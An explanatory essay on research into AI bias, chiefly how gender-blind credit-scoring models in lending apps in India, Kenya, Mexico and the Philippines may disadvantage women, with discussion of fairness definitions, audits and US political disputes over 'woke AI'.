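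In *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, Smith (2025) answered that researchers had repeatedly measured two problems. The first is that AI systems work less well for some groups, as Gender Shades had found with darker-skinned women and her own team had found with ChatGPT's responses to less favoured varieties of English. The second is that AI systems exaggerate stereotypes. In the image-generator study she co-wrote, only 16 percent of the pictures of financial analysts included women, who hold 43.9 percent of those jobs in the United States. She argued that calling such research ideological was itself a political act.

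Smith recommended that state leaders identify the biases AI is prone to before using it in government, and decide whether those biases are acceptable for the intended use. Sometimes this will mean not using AI. Otherwise, they should reduce the bias, for example through audits and human review. She also recommended that they keep basing public policy on the scientific consensus about AI bias, whatever the federal government does.

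Her evidence shows real, measurable differences in how AI treats people, but deciding what a developer should do about them also requires a value judgment. For example, pictures of financial analysts could match today's workforce or show equal numbers of women and men, and evidence alone cannot determine which is right. The title of her article leaves out this question.

The administration set out its case more fully in July 2025, in an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and criticised models that sacrifice accuracy to diversity goals. His example was an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. This is also a complaint about how a model represents groups of people, and researchers can test it with the methods Smith defended. Balestri's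 comparison of Google's and OpenAI's image models was such a test.

In December 2025 Trump extended the dispute to the states Smith had appealed to, ordering the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He argued that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination could force models to produce false results. Fairness and accuracy conflict in some cases but not in others. Surveying more female-headed households in Ghana would probably make the wealth estimates both fairer and more accurate. Requiring equal numbers of women and men in pictures of a job that is 90 percent male would make the pictures less accurate about who does that job today.

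## Her research on lending apps and gender-blind models

For her doctorate, Smith studied lending apps, which use phone data and machine learning to score people and offer them small loans. The apps' makers want to reach people whom banks leave out, many of them women. The makers commonly build gender-blind models, which do not use a person's gender as an input, because they believe this makes lending fair. Smith came to think that leaving gender out can hide how lending favours men.

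Smith (2025) interviewed 25 executives, data scientists and investors for *The Gendered Algorithm* to learn how lenders make these choices. She had invited more than 160 people. The interviews took place between August 2023 and February 2024 and lasted about an hour each. The interviewees' companies worked in low- and middle-income countries, including India, Kenya, Mexico and the Philippines. Seven of the 25 interviewees were women.

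### How the apps score people

With the user's permission, a lending app collects data from the phone. A model then estimates the person's ability and willingness to repay a loan. To judge ability, lenders look at income, spending and how steady the person's work is, which they can estimate from mobile money transactions or text messages about payments. To judge willingness, they look for signs of honesty and financial discipline. Some check for gambling apps or a large number of loan apps, and some use psychometric tests.

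One interviewee said that customers with more than 12 finance apps were more than twice as risky as those with fewer than five, and that people who take a lot of selfies tend to be worse at repaying loans. The company did not try to explain such patterns; "We really leave it to the machines," the interviewee said.

Several lenders get their first training data by making small loans largely at random and seeing who repays. This avoids copying an earlier lender's decisions, the danger Smith and Rustagi had described with credit cards. But it produces no data about women who have no smartphone or never apply.

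### Why developers leave gender out

The co-founder of an Indian lender told Smith that "data will never lie." His company does not collect its customers' gender, religion or race. Other interviewees said that a machine removes the prejudice of a loan officer who judges people by how they look. An executive in India said that the law there forbids lenders from using gender.

Some evidence supports the idea that automation helps. *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (2026) examines a bank in Peru that gave small-business applicants a psychometric score. The bank automatically offered a loan to everyone who scored above a threshold and left the rest to loan officers. Researchers compared women and men who scored just above or just below the threshold. Below it, where loan officers decided, women were less likely than men to take out a loan.

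But several of Smith's interviewees accepted that a model can still infer gender from income or type of employment. Kelly and Mirpourian (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias, Financial Inclusion, and Gender*, found that the largest digital lenders collect data on location, contacts, storage capacity and phone model, all of which might carry gender bias too. One interviewee argued for leaving gender out because the model can already infer it. This argument holds only if the model infers gender well enough to judge women's risk correctly.

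### What lenders reported about women

The interviewees' figures varied by country. The table shows them beside each country's place in the Global Gender Gap Index, which ranks 146 countries from most to least equal.

| Country | Women among borrowers | Rank for gender equality |
|---|---|---|
| India | 20–25% at one company, 30% at another | 129 |
| Kenya | About 35% at one company | 75 |
| Mexico | Close to half | 33 |
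| Philippines | Close to half | 25 |

Interviewees also said that women received smaller loans than men but repaid them better. "Women are just a much better bet if you are a bank," one data scientist said. These claims rest on the interviewees' recollections. Smith asked for raw data at the end of every interview. Nobody supplied any, but more than half of the interviewees gave approximate numbers.

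Smith pointed out that the gap is widest where women are least equal. That pattern is loose, since it comes from so few companies in four countries. At least two explanations are possible, that the models score women lower or that fewer women apply. Interviewees described some households where the man keeps the better phone and others where he does the borrowing. If women make up 30% of both applicants and borrowers, the lender is approving women and men at the same rate, but nobody outside the companies has the figures for applicants.

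### Encoded gender norms and customer profit

Smith introduced the term "encoded gender norms" for existing inequalities that a model learns and reproduces because nobody examined how its data and variables are gendered. For example, if a woman's income is irregular because she looks after her children, a model that rewards steady income gives her a low score, so she gets a small loan or none. She then has less chance to expand her business or build a repayment record, and these effects enter the data used to train later models, as women's lower credit limits did.

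The interviews add to the 2021 article by explaining why developers leave such variables in place. Many interviewees saw the data as the truth, and some saw lower scores for women as accurate or as a problem for society to solve.

Smith argued that formal employment may predict repayment reasonably well for a mortgage but poorly for a very small loan. A lender could check this by measuring how well employment predicts repayment on very small loans. Smith could not, because she had no access to the models.

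Lenders may also be predicting profit rather than repayment. Two large companies told Smith that their credit decisions depend on a customer's lifetime value, meaning the interest and fees they expect to earn from the customer over time, minus the cost of recruiting and serving them. Suppose a woman borrows $50 for a $5 fee and has a 95 percent chance of repaying. If a default costs the lender the whole loan, its expected profit is $2.25. If a man borrows $150, pays $20 in ordinary and late fees, and has a 90 percent chance of repaying, the expected profit is $3. A lender that ranks customers by profit will prefer him, although he is twice as likely to default.

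Smith offered this as a possible cause of the gap but could not measure it. She cited research on a Chinese lending platform where machine learning led to higher interest rates for women, who were no riskier than men but less sensitive to price. But profit does not always favour men. She also cited an International Finance Corporation survey in which 63 percent of the fintech companies that tailored products to women said women had a higher lifetime value than men, compared with 38 percent of the companies that did not tailor products to them.

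### How a gender-blind model can fail women

In a hypothetical group of 100 informal workers, everyone has the same data except for gender. Sixty are women, 90 percent of whom would repay a loan, and 40 are men, 70 percent of whom would. In total, 54 women and 28 men would repay, so a model that doesn't use gender gives everyone a score of 82. If the lender requires 85, it rejects them all, including the 54 women who would repay. A model that used gender would score the women at 90 and the men at 70, and the lender would approve the women.

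RappiCard, a credit card company in Mexico, took part in a real-world test of this idea as part of a project USAID had funded. Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2025) note in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* that online lenders still rely on conventional credit records and have not substantially expanded lending to people without them. The researchers found that dividing their machine learning model by gender could make the allocation of credit fairer without substantively affecting the accuracy of its predictions. In her Stanford Social Innovation Review follow-up, Smith reported that the women's model led to more approvals for women than a single gender-blind model, but she did not say how many more.

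Earlier research in the Dominican Republic suggested the same thing. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *MIT Technology Review on IPA Study on Gender-Specific Credit Scoring* (2019), 93 percent of women had higher scores when women and men had separate models. A higher score is not necessarily more accurate, so this figure alone does not show that the old scores were unfair.

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans that an online platform made in 2019. The platform's model did not use gender, so they estimated it from borrowers' first names. Loans to women returned 9.1 percent a year and loans to men 8.3 percent, which suggests that women were paying too much for the risk they posed.

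The platform kept its risk scores secret but shared the variables behind them, which the researchers used to build a gender-blind model. This model was accurate for men but slightly overestimated women's risk of default. Adding gender and race corrected the error. In a simulation, the new model raised women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points and lowered men's by 0.5. The gain for women was small, and the audit does not show whether it would be larger or smaller for a lending app in Kenya or India.

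### Three definitions of a fair model

Whether the gender-blind model in the example is unfair depends on the definition. Kelly and Mirpourian count dozens of them, but three are especially common in research on machine learning:

- **Independence:** the lender approves the same share of women and men.
- **Separation:** the model makes each kind of mistake equally often for women and men. For example, it refuses the same share of the women who would repay as of the men who would.
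- **Sufficiency:** a given score implies the same repayment rate for women and men.

When the lender refuses all 100 workers, it meets independence, because it approves nobody of either gender, and separation, because it refuses every reliable woman and every reliable man. But it fails sufficiency, because a score of 82 means a 90 percent repayment rate among the women and 70 percent among the men. Separate scores meet sufficiency but fail the other two definitions. If women and men repay at different rates, a model that makes some mistakes generally cannot satisfy all three.

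Few of the lenders had chosen among such definitions. In her Oxford thesis, also called *The Gendered Algorithm* (2025), Smith reported that some interviewees thought their apps were fair because the model had no demographic data, or because anyone with a smartphone could apply. Others judged fairness by results, such as reaching people without bank accounts or predicting repayment accurately.

One company did describe adjusting its model's results for fairness. It tried to give different groups of customers the same loss ratio, which is the lender's losses on a group divided by its earnings from that group. If the lender earns $100 from one group and loses $30, the ratio is 30 percent. If it earns $200 from another group and loses $60, the ratio is the same. Smith objected that this can favour people who generate more money over people who repay more reliably. The ratio also doesn't show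 whom the lender refused.

### Should lenders use gender?

US law prohibits lenders from using gender to set loan terms. It also restricts neutral-looking practices that disadvantage women, unless differences in creditworthiness justify them. Coots and colleagues point out that a gender-blind model that overestimates women's risk may break the second rule, but using gender to correct it would break the first. Courts have also rejected market forces as a justification, so a lender would struggle to defend charging women more on the grounds that they are less likely to shop around.

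There are also moral reasons for the ban. Lenders long used sex to deny women credit, and a complete ban on using it is easier to enforce than a rule against misusing it. Using gender can also deny people loans because of how others of their gender behave, rather than anything they have done themselves. If the lender in the example lowered its cut-off from 85 to 80, the blind model would approve everyone, while the model that knew applicants' gender would reject all 40 men, including 28 who would have repaid.

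Greater accuracy can also hurt people who have faced discrimination. The blind model in the American audit underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers. Using race and gender to correct this would have cut their approval rate by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Anyone who supports using gender because it improves accuracy has to explain why the same argument does not apply to race.

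In the interview study, Smith recommended that lenders audit their results for different groups and examine how their data and variables are gendered. In the thesis, she left open whether models should take account of gender and argued that the people affected should have a say. She also accepted one chief executive's point that lending to people who cannot repay seriously harms them, so equal numbers of loans are not necessarily fair.

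To audit its model, a lender still has to know, or at least estimate, which borrowers are women. A lender that refuses on principle to collect gender cannot easily find out whether its model works for women. It could collect gender for audits but keep it out of the scoring model, so that it wouldn't affect anyone's loan. But if the audit found that women and men with identical data repay at different rates, as in the example, the lender would need better variables to fix the problem, and these may not exist.

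### Does better repayment point to discrimination?

Lenders told Smith that women repay better than men but get fewer and smaller loans. She saw this as a contradiction, and called it a market inefficiency and a sign of potential discrimination.

A higher repayment rate among women does not by itself show that a lender held them to a stricter standard than men. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. Half of the women it approves have a 98 percent chance and half have an 84 percent chance, for an average of 91 percent. Half of the men it approves have an 84 percent chance and half have an 82 percent chance, for an average of 83 percent. The women repay more often even though everyone faced the same cut-off. Coots and colleagues describe this problem, which researchers call inframarginality.

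A better test compares repayment rates among men and women who only just qualified for a loan. If 88 percent of those women repay and only 80 percent of those men do, the lender is holding women to a stricter standard. The American audit came closer to this comparison. It compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate, whom the lender therefore probably considered about equally risky, and found that women defaulted less often than men.

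Nobody has published such a comparison for the companies in Smith's study. Since fewer women apply, those who do may be unusually reliable. Smaller loans may also be easier to repay, although the interviewees' comments suggested to Smith that women did better whatever the loan size. What the lenders said is a good reason to audit them, but it does not establish that their models discriminate.

### What users in Kenya reported

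For the thesis, Smith also surveyed 342 users of one lender's app in Kenya in April 2024. The lender invited about 15,000 people, and those who completed the survey received $3. Women made up 47 percent of the sample because Smith set quotas; the lender estimated that about 60 percent of its borrowers were men. More than half of the respondents had a university degree, compared with 3.5 percent of Kenyans, and 44 percent had borrowed from a bank, about twice the national rate. The survey therefore describes fairly well-off people who already had the app and leaves out the women the app failed to reach.

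Among these users, 38 percent of women and 46 percent of men said they had paid late, and 11 percent of women and 15 percent of men said they had defaulted. Both differences fit what the lenders had told Smith, but neither was statistically significant, meaning gaps this large could easily arise by chance in a sample this small.

The evidence on loan size is also uncertain. The median loan was 11,750 shillings (about $91) for women and 14,000 shillings ($108) for men, a difference that was not statistically significant either. Smith still described the gap as significant because some of her tests on smaller loans were statistically significant, but the plausible range for her estimates of those gaps included zero. The app sets each person's borrowing limit, and she could not tell whether it offered women less or women chose to borrow less.

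Women and men reported similar benefits overall. Among self-employed women, 96 percent said their latest loan had made them more hopeful about the future, compared with 84 percent of everyone else. 12.5 percent of women needed help with the app, compared with 6 percent of men, but the difference was no longer significant once Smith accounted for factors such as age and education.

The most worrying result was that nearly 23 percent of rural women said they had failed to get a loan offer, compared with about 6 percent of the whole sample. Differences in repayment did not explain this, and Smith suspected a problem in the lender's algorithm. But the sample included only about 22 rural women, so the finding is based on five people.

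Smith also collected 234,740 reviews of the app from Google's app store and guessed the gender of 18,799 reviewers from their names. Women mentioned being refused a loan slightly more often than men (1.12 percent against 0.81 percent). This could mean that the app refused more women, or that women were more likely to write about it. The lender, which has made more than 3 million loans in Kenya, could settle the question from its own records, and Smith recommended that it analyse them by gender.
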